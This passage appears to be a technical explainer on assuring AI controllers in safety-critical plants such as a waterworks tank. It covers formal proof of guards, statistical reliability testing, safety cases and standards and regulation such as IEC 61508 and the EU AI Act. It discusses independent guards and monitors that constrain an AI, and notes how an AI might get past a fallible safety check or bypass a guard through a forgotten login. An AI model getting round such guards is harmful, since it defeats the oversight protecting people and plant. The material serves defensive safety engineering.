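Engineers also have to turn the model into running code without invalidating their proof. They translate the monitor's formula into a program, replace exact numbers with rounded ones, compile the program and run it on a computer that also runs other programs. If those programs delay one check by 10 seconds, the tank's AI can add another 10 cm of water, and the water reaches the brim before the valve closes. If the waterworks stores the neural network's numbers with fewer digits so that it fits on a small computer, it runs a different network from the one it verified.

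### Why engineers prove the guard and not the AI

If the guard keeps the tank safe whatever the AI commands, engineers need to prove the guard correct but don't need to prove anything about the AI. Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating formal proof on parts whose correctness people can specify and check independently. They add that proving a property of a model is useful in practice only if that property relates to what the whole system has to do.

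The argument depends on four premises, and mathematics alone can't establish any of them.

| Premise | How it could fail at the waterworks | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | The guard prevents overflow, but the AI starts and stops the pump so often that pressure surges burst a pipe | A hazard study by people who know the plant |
| The plant model is sound | Rainwater enters through a damaged roof | Trials on the plant, and a runtime check such as ModelPlex |
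| Measurements are accurate within the stated error | The gauge sticks at 3.0 m | Comparison with gauges of other kinds |
| The AI can't bypass the guard | A forgotten maintenance login can write to the pump's drive | An inspection of the network, and attempts to get past the guard |

An accident can happen only if at least one premise fails, so the chance of an accident is at most the sum of the premises' chances of failing. If each of the four premises has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the proof can guarantee only that the risk of an accident is no more than 4 percent a year. Adding a second gauge might lower that figure, but rechecking the proof won't.

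The hardest premise to test is that the hazard list is complete. A runtime check can detect an unexpected rise in the water, but no instrument at the tank can detect a hazard nobody has thought of.

Proving what one can about a small neural network is still worthwhile. A guard may keep the tank safe while the AI triggers it every hour, which interrupts the supply and wears out the valve. A proof that the AI never exceeds the guard's limit within a stated range of conditions would show that the guard won't have to intervene there. Such proofs matter more where the backup is poor, as on a power grid that can't simply stop. They are not currently possible for a language model, so its safety argument has to depend entirely on the guard.

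### What AI-written proofs change

The effort required has long kept proofs out of most plants. Vojdani's lecture slides, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (2026), list "high modeling cost" as the weakness of formal verification and the inability to show the absence of bugs as the weakness of testing. AI is now reducing the effort that proofs take. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the enormous human effort that computer-checked proofs used to take, and then an AI coding agent at work in February 2026.

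In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark gave success rates of 27 percent for the proof language Lean, 44 percent for Rust and 82 percent for Dafny. Even the lowest rate is useful, because a proof checker rejects the failures and the AI can try again. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whereas an AI may get past a fallible safety check if it tries often enough.

Developers also use AI to write verification tools. Vibecheck, built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164 with no recorded wrong answers. But few people will have read all its code, which is another reason to want tools whose answers a small, separate program can check.

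Now that proofs cost less, a waterworks could prove its filter again after every change to the tank. But the proof still doesn't show whether the specification, the statement being proved, is the right one. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to prove that the tank never overflows. The agent can't, so it adds the assumption that customers always draw at least 0.03 m³/s, which was true throughout ten years of records. The proof now passes every check, but it doesn't apply when a crew shuts the outlet, because the draw then falls below 0.03 m³/s.

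Some requirements are also hard to state in the languages that verification tools accept. The designers of the power-flow problems had to build the grid's equations into the neural network itself, because the competition's original format couldn't express sines and cosines. A new version of the format, released in 2026, allows more complex properties, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the limited range of properties among the challenges in verifying neural networks.

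A contributor to the Lean community's forum argues that humans should "own" the specification and take responsibility for it. This is manageable for the tank because the specification and its assumptions should fit on a page, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines. The operators and the repair crew can read that page, and somebody who has shut the outlet at night would probably question the line about 0.03 m³/s.

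## Testing and operating records as evidence

A proof covers only a plant that matches its assumptions, so the waterworks also has to run the real AI and its guards and count their failures. A few hundred failure-free trials can support a modest reliability claim, but the strictest claims would need more operating time than any plant will ever have.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a guard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is *p*. If the tests are independent, the guard passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. To claim a PFD of *p* or better with 99 percent confidence, engineers run enough tests that a guard with a PFD of exactly *p* would pass them all only 1 percent of the time:

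e<sup>−*np*</sup> = 0.01, so *n* = ln(100) / *p* ≈ 4.6 / *p*

The same rule works for continuous operation, with hours in place of tests and failures per hour in place of the PFD.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| PFD of 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2 | 460 demands |
| PFD of 0.001, the upper limit for SIL 3 | 4,600 demands |
| PFD of 0.0001, the upper limit for SIL 4 | 46,000 demands |
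| 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 525,000 years |

The 99 percent means that a guard that isn't good enough has at most a 1 percent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this guard is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test. If the guard fails once and nobody changes it, the total amount of testing required rises from 4.6/*p* to about 6.6/*p*.

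The tests also have to resemble real demands. A technician could lift the tank's float 460 times in a day, which would show that the switch works today but not how likely it is to corrode within a year.

ENEOS has run its distillation tower for four years without a problem caused by the AI. By the 4.6 rule, that supports a claim of no more than one such problem every ten months or so. That rate is about 13 times higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest rate HSE accepts as a claim for ordinary controls. The AI may have done much better than that, but four years at one tower is too little evidence to show it. The limits around the AI may also have corrected some mistakes before they caused a problem.

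Rare situations take the longest to test. If crews shut the tank's outlet twice a year, it would take 230 years to record 460 closures. Forty similar tanks running the same AI would reach that number in just under six years, provided nobody retrained the AI in the meantime.

### Why the strictest claims are out of reach

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour is the usual limit for catastrophic failures in aviation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

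Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, treated the software as a black box with a constant chance of failure on each input, and assumed that testing runs no faster than real operation. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method workable. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

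They allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 months instead of a million years. The tank's AI is also fairly slow, at 360 commands an hour. Showing 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about 1.7 trillion simulated commands, which 1,000 computers could finish in 19 days at a thousandth of a second per command. Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a plant this simple. However, the result would apply to the simulated tank, and if the simulated outlet never shuts, the tests can't show how the AI would perform when the real one does.

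Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what somebody with no prior opinion should expect after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure. If the failure rate is constant and the test conditions match real use, the chance of a further *t* hours without failure is

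*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run that long. Strong prior belief in the program's reliability can shorten the wait, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on that belief. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 has to start out believing that the odds are nearly that good.

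Littlewood and Strigini discuss avoiding the problem by designing the plant so that it doesn't need such reliability from software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a probability of failure on demand (PFD) better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

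### Combining test results with prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a guard before they test it. They may have reviewed its design, proved parts of it correct and seen similar guards work for years. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify one, and when tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details they made up.

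Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the mathematics finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those statements could give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the formula for an assessor who has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε and wants to claim that it is at most *p*, a weaker bound. With no failures in *n* tests, the worst prior puts θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above *p*. The confidence in the claim is then at least

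θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the waterworks wants to claim that its decision module, which switches from the AI to the backup, fails on at most one demand in 1,000. An assessor is 90 percent confident, based on the design review and the record of similar modules, that the true failure rate is at most one in 10,000. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the assessor's confidence in the waterworks' claim is about 96 percent, and after 2,700 it passes 99 percent. An assessor who started with 50 percent confidence in the one-in-10,000 rate would need about 5,100 failure-free demands to pass 99 percent.

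The prior confidence therefore has to come from a reliable source. For a simple module, it could be the fraction of similar modules, checked the same way, that proved sound. Such a record rarely exists for a learned controller. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning.

*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier report that Adelard wrote for ONR, considers the method compatible with British nuclear principles but overstates its merits by praising its "absolute conservatism". Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the conservatism is relative, because the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another and the result also depends on the statistical model.

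*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how much the detail in an operating log matters for a monitor that can override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log records only "failure", an assessor may conclude that a modest further run without failures restores 95 percent confidence. An analysis that separates the two kinds of failure can show that no amount of further operation will restore it. This happens when the assessor initially thought the monitor might never make one of the two kinds of mistake, and it then makes one. The mistake rules out that possibility, and under the worst-case interpretation, the monitor's earlier successes were luck.

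They also warn that if the assessor has some doubt that successive decisions are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as failure-free operation continues, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run may only mean that conditions stayed easy. The tank's ten years of records are an example, because customers always drew water during that time.

### A complex channel beside one that may be perfect

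Two separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't simply multiply their probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) to find the chance that both fail. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where a similar multiplication is valid. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly call it faultless, and its required PFD was 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all.

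Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. If B is perfect, it never fails through a design fault, so the pair can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

chance that both fail ≤ (PFD of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

With 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the bound is 10⁻⁵. Testing A to 10⁻³ takes 4,600 demands, while testing the pair directly to 10⁻⁵ would take 460,000.

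Multiplying A's probability of failing on a given demand by B's probability of being imperfect requires the two events to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby argue that they are, once the two probabilities are known, because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and not of its behaviour on one demand. A demand hard enough to make A fail doesn't make B any more likely to contain a fault.

In practice, however, an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and doubts about one may spread to the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* that some shared mistake defeats both channels. The bound becomes approximately

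*C* + (PFD of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

If *C* is 10⁻⁵, the total doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If *C* is 10⁻³, the total is slightly above 10⁻³, and the assessor can claim almost no benefit from adding B.

Shared mistakes of this kind happen. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one rated healthier sent the commands. That computer produced the right commands but couldn't transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one misconception about how to judge a computer's health.

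Another method avoids estimating *C*. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that A's PFD is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85 percent confident that the pair's PFD is below 10⁻⁸. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", and it holds even if the doubts are linked. However, 15 percent is a lot of doubt for a dangerous plant.

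At the waterworks, A could be the backup controller with its decision module, and B the float switch and relay. The float switch can wear out even if its design is perfect, but Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures aside for simplicity. The trip's PFD from wear is 0.0088, nearly as large as the 0.01 allowed for imperfection. If wear is independent of A's failures, the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. B can also stop the pump needlessly, so adding it has a drawback even if it never misses a demand.

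### What engineers test

Hardware-in-the-loop trials connect the real control equipment to a simulated plant. The waterworks could run its actual AI computer, pump controller and relay while software calculates the water level and sends it to them in place of the gauge reading. Engineers can then test how the equipment responds to an overflow repeatedly without spilling any water. These trials reveal delays and wiring mistakes that a pure simulation leaves out.

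The same rig allows fault injection, in which engineers cause faults on purpose and check the response.

| Injected fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck gauge | Hold the reading at 3.0 m while the simulated water rises | The comparison with the flow meters detects it, and the trip stops the pump |
| Lost connection | Unplug the network cable just after a command for full inflow | The command expires after 30 seconds |
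| Meaningless command | Send an undefined value instead of a number | The pump controller uses its default |
| Overloaded computer | Run other programs beside the decision module | The backup still closes the valve in time |

Fault injection tests whether a guard handles a particular fault, but not how often that fault occurs, so passing all four tests isn't enough to calculate the guard's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

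Rare-event simulation makes unusual situations more common than they are in reality, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to compensate. Suppose the outlet is shut in one real episode out of 1,000, and the AI would overfill the tank in a tenth of those. Ordinary simulation needs 10,000 episodes on average to produce one failure. If engineers shut the outlet in half of the simulated episodes, 1,000 episodes produce about 50 failures. Each counts as 1/500 of a failure, because closures are 500 times as common in the simulator as in reality. The estimate is still one failure in 10,000 episodes, but it is based on about 50 failures instead of one. Its accuracy depends on the figure for how often crews shut the outlet, and it can't account for situations that nobody put into the simulator.

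In shadow mode, the AI runs at the real plant without authority. This exposes it to real sensors and customers, but it never faces the results of its own commands. If the AI would have sent 0.01 m³/s more than the operators did, the water in the tank would have been 1.8 m higher after an hour. The records can't show how the AI would have responded as the water rose, so engineers have to simulate its response. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar difficulty with monitors. When a monitor brakes a car and nothing bad happens, somebody still has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

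After shadow mode, the owner can increase the AI's authority in stages, each of which limits the harm from a failure while evidence accumulates for the next. The number of sites should also grow slowly. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen one tank run for a year without a failure should give even odds that the next tank-year will also pass without one. If the waterworks then installs the AI at all forty tanks, that next tank-year will take only nine days. Evidence from one stage also covers only that stage's range, so a failure-free year with the inflow capped at 0.10 m³/s doesn't show what the AI would do with 0.20 m³/s.

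Guards need testing throughout their service, and tests of software guards can produce evidence quickly. A technician could feed the decision module at each tank a false reading of 4.7 m once a month and time how long the valve takes to close. Forty tanks would give 480 tests a year. If the tests resembled real demands and all passed, they would be enough to claim with 99 percent confidence that the shared software's PFD is no higher than 0.01.

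### What an update does to old evidence

Every calculation above assumes that the system stays the same. Retraining changes the numbers inside the AI, and nobody can be sure which of its responses change as a result. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore considers it probably infeasible to support a claim about new machine-learning software with data from earlier versions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can make a program worse, by any amount, so confidence in the repair has to come from a long run without failures afterwards. An AI that keeps learning in service never stays the same long enough for such a run, and Adelard expects that assuring one would be infeasible in most cases.

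Discarding all the old evidence after a mild change may be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer traffic. Their assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and more winter driving eventually stops helping. They leave software updates for future work. Retraining is a harder case because an assessor can use weather statistics to show that summer is easier, but has no comparable figures to show that a retrained AI is no worse.

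Evidence about an independent guard can remain valid after the AI is retrained, because the guard has not changed. The tank's float switch responds to the water level, whatever caused it to rise, and the pump still limits how fast the water can rise. The proof of the switching design also holds, because it covers every possible command.

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) measured by testing may not hold after the AI changes, because it is an average over the demands that occurred during testing. Zhao and colleagues note that changing the AI also changes the failures that its safety subsystem has to catch. Suppose a backup controller fails on one in 10,000 slow rises in the water level but on one in 100 rapid swings. With the old AI, 1 percent of demands were rapid swings, so the backup's PFD was about 0.0002. If half of the new AI's demands are rapid swings, the PFD is about 0.005,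 or 25 times higher, even though the backup is unchanged.

While the retrained AI is still on the test rig, the waterworks can compare the kinds of demand it causes with those in the guard's test records. It should also compare how often they occur. If the new AI triggers the trip every month instead of every five years, the contactor will wear faster than was assumed when its failure rate was estimated. Raising the inflow cap or fitting a larger pump can also create demands outside those records, because the water can then rise faster than in any earlier test.

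## Safety cases, standards and regulatory acceptance

The waterworks now has a proof of its switching rule, test records for its trip and an estimate of how often the AI goes wrong. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to let the AI run the tank. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain has required a safety case for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, in response to the fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

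### A safety case for the tank

Suppose an overflow from a tank would flood an occupied pump room, and the waterworks wants to claim that the tank will overflow no more than once in 1,000 years. The AI reads one level gauge and drives the pump. The backup controller reads a second gauge and closes the inlet valve. The trip has its own float switch and cuts the pump's power.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
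|---|---|---|
| The AI starts to overfill the tank at most once in 5 years | Crews shut the outlet twice a year, and the AI failed in one simulated closure out of ten | The simulator may leave out other things that happen when a main bursts |
| The backup stops at least four in five of these events | The proof of the switching rule, and monthly tests with a false high reading | The proof assumes that the gauge is accurate to 5 cm |
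| The trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most 0.0088 | Failure data for the parts, and yearly tests of the whole chain | The figure leaves out design faults |
| No single fault disables two of these layers | An inspection of sensors, wiring, power, logins and maintenance | Inspectors find only the links they look for |

If the backup misses one event in five, the trip has to act once in 25 years. Multiplying that rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives one overflow in about 2,800 years, so the claim has some margin.

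The assessor also has to combine the doubts about the four supporting claims. If there is 5 percent doubt about each, the total doubt could be as high as 20 percent. The case covers only overflow, so the waterworks needs a separate argument that the tank won't run dry when firefighters need water.

### How one shared sensor defeats the case

Suppose a contractor removes the float switch and the second gauge and connects all three layers to the AI's gauge, which is newer. Gauges of this type stick at a low reading about once in 200 years. That rate is slightly better than the float switch's, so the trip's calculated PFD improves from 0.0088 to about 0.0082.

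But when the gauge does stick, the AI keeps filling the tank, the backup leaves the valve open and the trip never acts. The tank now overflows about once in 200 years, five times as often as the waterworks claimed. Only the fourth row of the table is false, and its evidence is an inspection done before the contractor arrived. So the owner has to review the case after every change to the plant, including changes that seem to be improvements.

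### What AMLAS, UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0 demand

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing safety cases for any kind of system.

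| Method | Subject | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The learned model | Evidence at six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment | Whether the hazard study of the whole plant was right |
| UL 4600 | The whole product throughout its life | A case that addresses long lists of topics, an independent assessment, and measurements in service that test the claims | How to argue each point, and how much risk is acceptable |
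| Assurance 2.0 | The reasoning in the case | Logically valid steps, evidence weighed against other explanations, and a record of attempts to defeat the argument | Which hazards to consider |

AMLAS would probably expose the gap in the AI's training, because developers have to show that their data cover the conditions the model will meet, and the ten years of records include no shut outlet. But AMLAS takes the model's safety requirements from an earlier study of the plant, so it would not reveal the contractor's wiring.

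An assessor using UL 4600 would have a better chance of finding the wiring, because the standard covers maintenance and faults that affect several parts at once. Measurements in service would also help. If the tank's case is right, the trip acts on average once in 25 years and the chance of two trips in the same year is less than one in 1,000, so two trips in a year would be strong evidence that the case is wrong. Conformance with UL 4600 does not guarantee a safe product, because the assessor mainly judges how thorough the case is.

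Assurance 2.0 requires the author to justify multiplying the three figures together, so they could not treat the fourth row of the table, on independence, as a formality.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who write a safety case usually already believe the system is safe, and may collect the evidence that agrees with them. She said engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard study.

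A British inquiry had described a fatal example two years earlier. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had misjudged the fire hazard and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. It would be the same mistake to assume the tank is safe because its ten years have been uneventful.

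Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making the search for flaws part of the safety case. A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim, such as a trial in which the AI overfills the tank in half of all closures. Others show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the discovery that technicians had tested the trip with the pump disconnected. Whoever writes the case records every defeater and either answers it with evidence, changes the design, or lists it as a remaining doubt.

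They also want authors to ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One way to measure this is the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Ten years without an overflow is almost no evidence that the AI can handle a shut outlet, because nobody shut the outlet in that time. The record would be almost equally likely if the AI couldn't handle one (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Twenty correct responses to simulated closures are better evidence, because they are about seven times as likely from an AI that errs once in 100 closures as from one that errs once in ten.

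Searching for defeaters reduces the bias but does not remove it. A team that overlooked the contractor's wiring while writing the case may overlook it again while attacking the case. The search should be done by people who gain nothing from approval and who can walk round the plant.

Adelard mentions writing safety cases as a possible use of generative AI in the nuclear industry. This could make the bias worse, because a language model asked to argue that a plant is safe may produce a fluent argument even if the plant is unsafe. The model might be more useful for suggesting defeaters, provided somebody checks them at the site. In 2023 ONR helped to fund a research project in which Adelard prepared example safety cases about AI itself to find out which parts are hard to justify.

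### IEC 61508 and its revision

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, it recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. This guidance covers AI that corrects faults, which is narrower than most of the uses people now have in mind.

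A developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after justifying it to the assessor, but the industry has often treated the label as a ban. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in critical infrastructure. In the same year, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German workplace safety standards commission KAN, found nothing usable about AI in IEC 61508 and no plan to add anything in the revision.

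That plan has since changed. The draft third edition sorts software into three technology classes, using a scheme from ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 (2024). The British standards body BSI's page for the 2025 draft, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, sets out how far the standard would apply to each class.

| Class | Meaning | Coverage in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can meet existing safety standards | Covered |
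| II | Existing standards are not enough, but known additional methods can fill the gap | Covered, together with the new specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No known set of methods fills the gap | Only the hardware that runs the software |

A tiny network such as the two-neuron example might qualify for class I or II. A large language model would probably fall into class III, so the new edition would offer no way to give its software a SIL.

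The revision is nearly finished. IEC closed the final vote on the general part on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC says the part on hardware and systems will also contain new requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions. Those requirements could matter more to the waterworks than the clause on AI, because the plant's safety case depends on the AI, the backup and the trip having separate sensors that don't fail together.

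The companion specification, TS 22440, is further from completion. The ISO/IEC committee on AI is developing it jointly with IEC's committee for IEC 61508. Its third part, a set of worked examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. Developers of class II systems will need the TS 22440 series as well as the new edition.

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. It grades AI by how close it is to a safety function. One grade covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, and another covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on it. The tank's AI arguably belongs in the first grade, because its mistakes determine how often the trip has to act.

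Railway engineers are moving more cautiously. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment to the European railway software standard that would acknowledge AI's potential, but only outside safety-critical areas.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data and keep logs. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

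The Act lets providers make a system robust through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a backup controller could help with compliance. For infrastructure systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body, so an owner who wants independent scrutiny of the safety case will have to arrange it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, as the law firm DLA Piper confirms. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, they start on 2 August 2028. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the obligations on risk management, data and human oversight are otherwise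 unchanged.

One reason for the delay is a lack of standards. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to an official European standard for it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

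The July regulation also changes the definition of a safety component. Under its preamble, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation. A learned filter sold to prevent overflows would therefore perform a safety function, while an AI intended only to save pumping energy would not.

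The waterworks should be careful about relying on this exclusion, because the preamble's exclusions concern only the first test in the 2024 definition. The second test covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, so an AI that could flood an occupied pump room might still meet it. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, advises providers to check their earlier classifications against the new wording.

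The EU treats machinery and aviation differently. Articles 2 and 3 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 require the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. A manufacturer that builds a learned overflow guard into its pumps could come under the machinery rules.

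EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first detailed proposal for AI in November 2025. It covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It is limited to models that learn from recorded data, so it would exclude a controller that learned by trial and reward, as the one at ENEOS did. Aviation already has a standard for switching to a trusted backup, ASTM F3269, which avoids certifying the learned part directly.

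### A map from three nuclear regulators

In their 2024 paper, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. The entries below apply this classification to the waterworks.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Region 1: the AI suggests when to clean the tank | Region 2: the AI sets the inflow, and any overflow runs into a drain |
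| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: the AI plans maintenance for the trip | Region 4: the AI sets the inflow above an occupied pump room |

Developers may have the most flexibility in region 1. In region 3, people have time to check the AI's output, but an error they miss could stay hidden in a safety system for years. In region 4, they may not have time to check it. The waterworks could move its AI from region 4 to region 2 by building a drain, without changing the AI's software.

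The regulators write that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and conclude that the integrity of the system may have to come from its architecture. If conventional equipment limits the AI's output to a safe range, an unexpected failure of the AI may have no consequences.

This is a serious objection to the tank's safety case, whose first row contains the claim that the AI fails in only one closure out of ten. An assessor who rejected that figure might assume that the AI fails every time. The trip would then have to act about once in 2.5 years, and the tank would overflow about once in 280 years. With the two-out-of-three trip, whose PFD is 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, it would overflow about once in 3,500 years. The waterworks could therefore meet its target without claiming anything about the AI's reliability during closures, but it would need two more trip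 channels.

Architectural safeguards are not enough in every case. The regulators see little chance of justifying AI at present where the consequences are very serious and conventional equipment cannot intervene effectively. They are more relaxed where AI clearly reduces danger to people. For instance, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box might occasionally damage the box, but it would reduce the operators' radiation dose.

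For a use that no standard covers, such as an AI adviser in a control room, the three regulators' paper suggests a gap analysis. The operator identifies the closest existing standards, lists what they do not address, and finds another way to control each remaining risk. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and approval by one regulator does not commit the others to approve.

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that the framework is generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification. The supporting study, by the Southwest Research Institute, found potential gaps in 71 guides, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The largest group concerned periodic testing and monitoring, which the guides imply a person does.

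Most of the regulations require only that an action be completed, whether by a person or a machine. A few are stricter. For example, models of a reactor's emergency core cooling must be based on physics, which rules out purely data-driven models.

The NRC's international work in 2026 includes a project with France and Germany on software that analyses written event reports. The software could help inspectors, but the project won't settle whether an AI may be allowed to move a control rod. The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence" on its website, although the research projects it lists there use ordinary machine learning and language processing.

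### Advice for other infrastructure

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance for all kinds of critical infrastructure. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to make sure every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual operation at thresholds the owner sets in advance.

Much of the remaining advice helps owners preserve their ability to operate without the AI. Contracts with suppliers should specify when the owner can turn AI features off. Owners should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that after an overflow at the waterworks, investigators could tell whether the AI or an operator had commanded full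 inflow.

ENEOS follows only part of this advice. It can still switch back to its conventional controls, but its operators do not approve the AI's commands. For AI that actively changes control logic, CISA suggests building in points where a person intervenes. The tank's operators could not approve a command every 10 seconds, but they could approve the range of levels for the next day and leave the individual commands to the AI.

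### Where the documents disagree

An owner must follow a standard or guidance only if a law, licence or contract requires it. Standards and guidance also differ on whether AI may perform a safety function.

| Document | Status | May AI perform a safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties for infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the provider meets the duties for high-risk systems |
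| US nuclear regulations | Law | Most do not specify whether a person or a machine acts |
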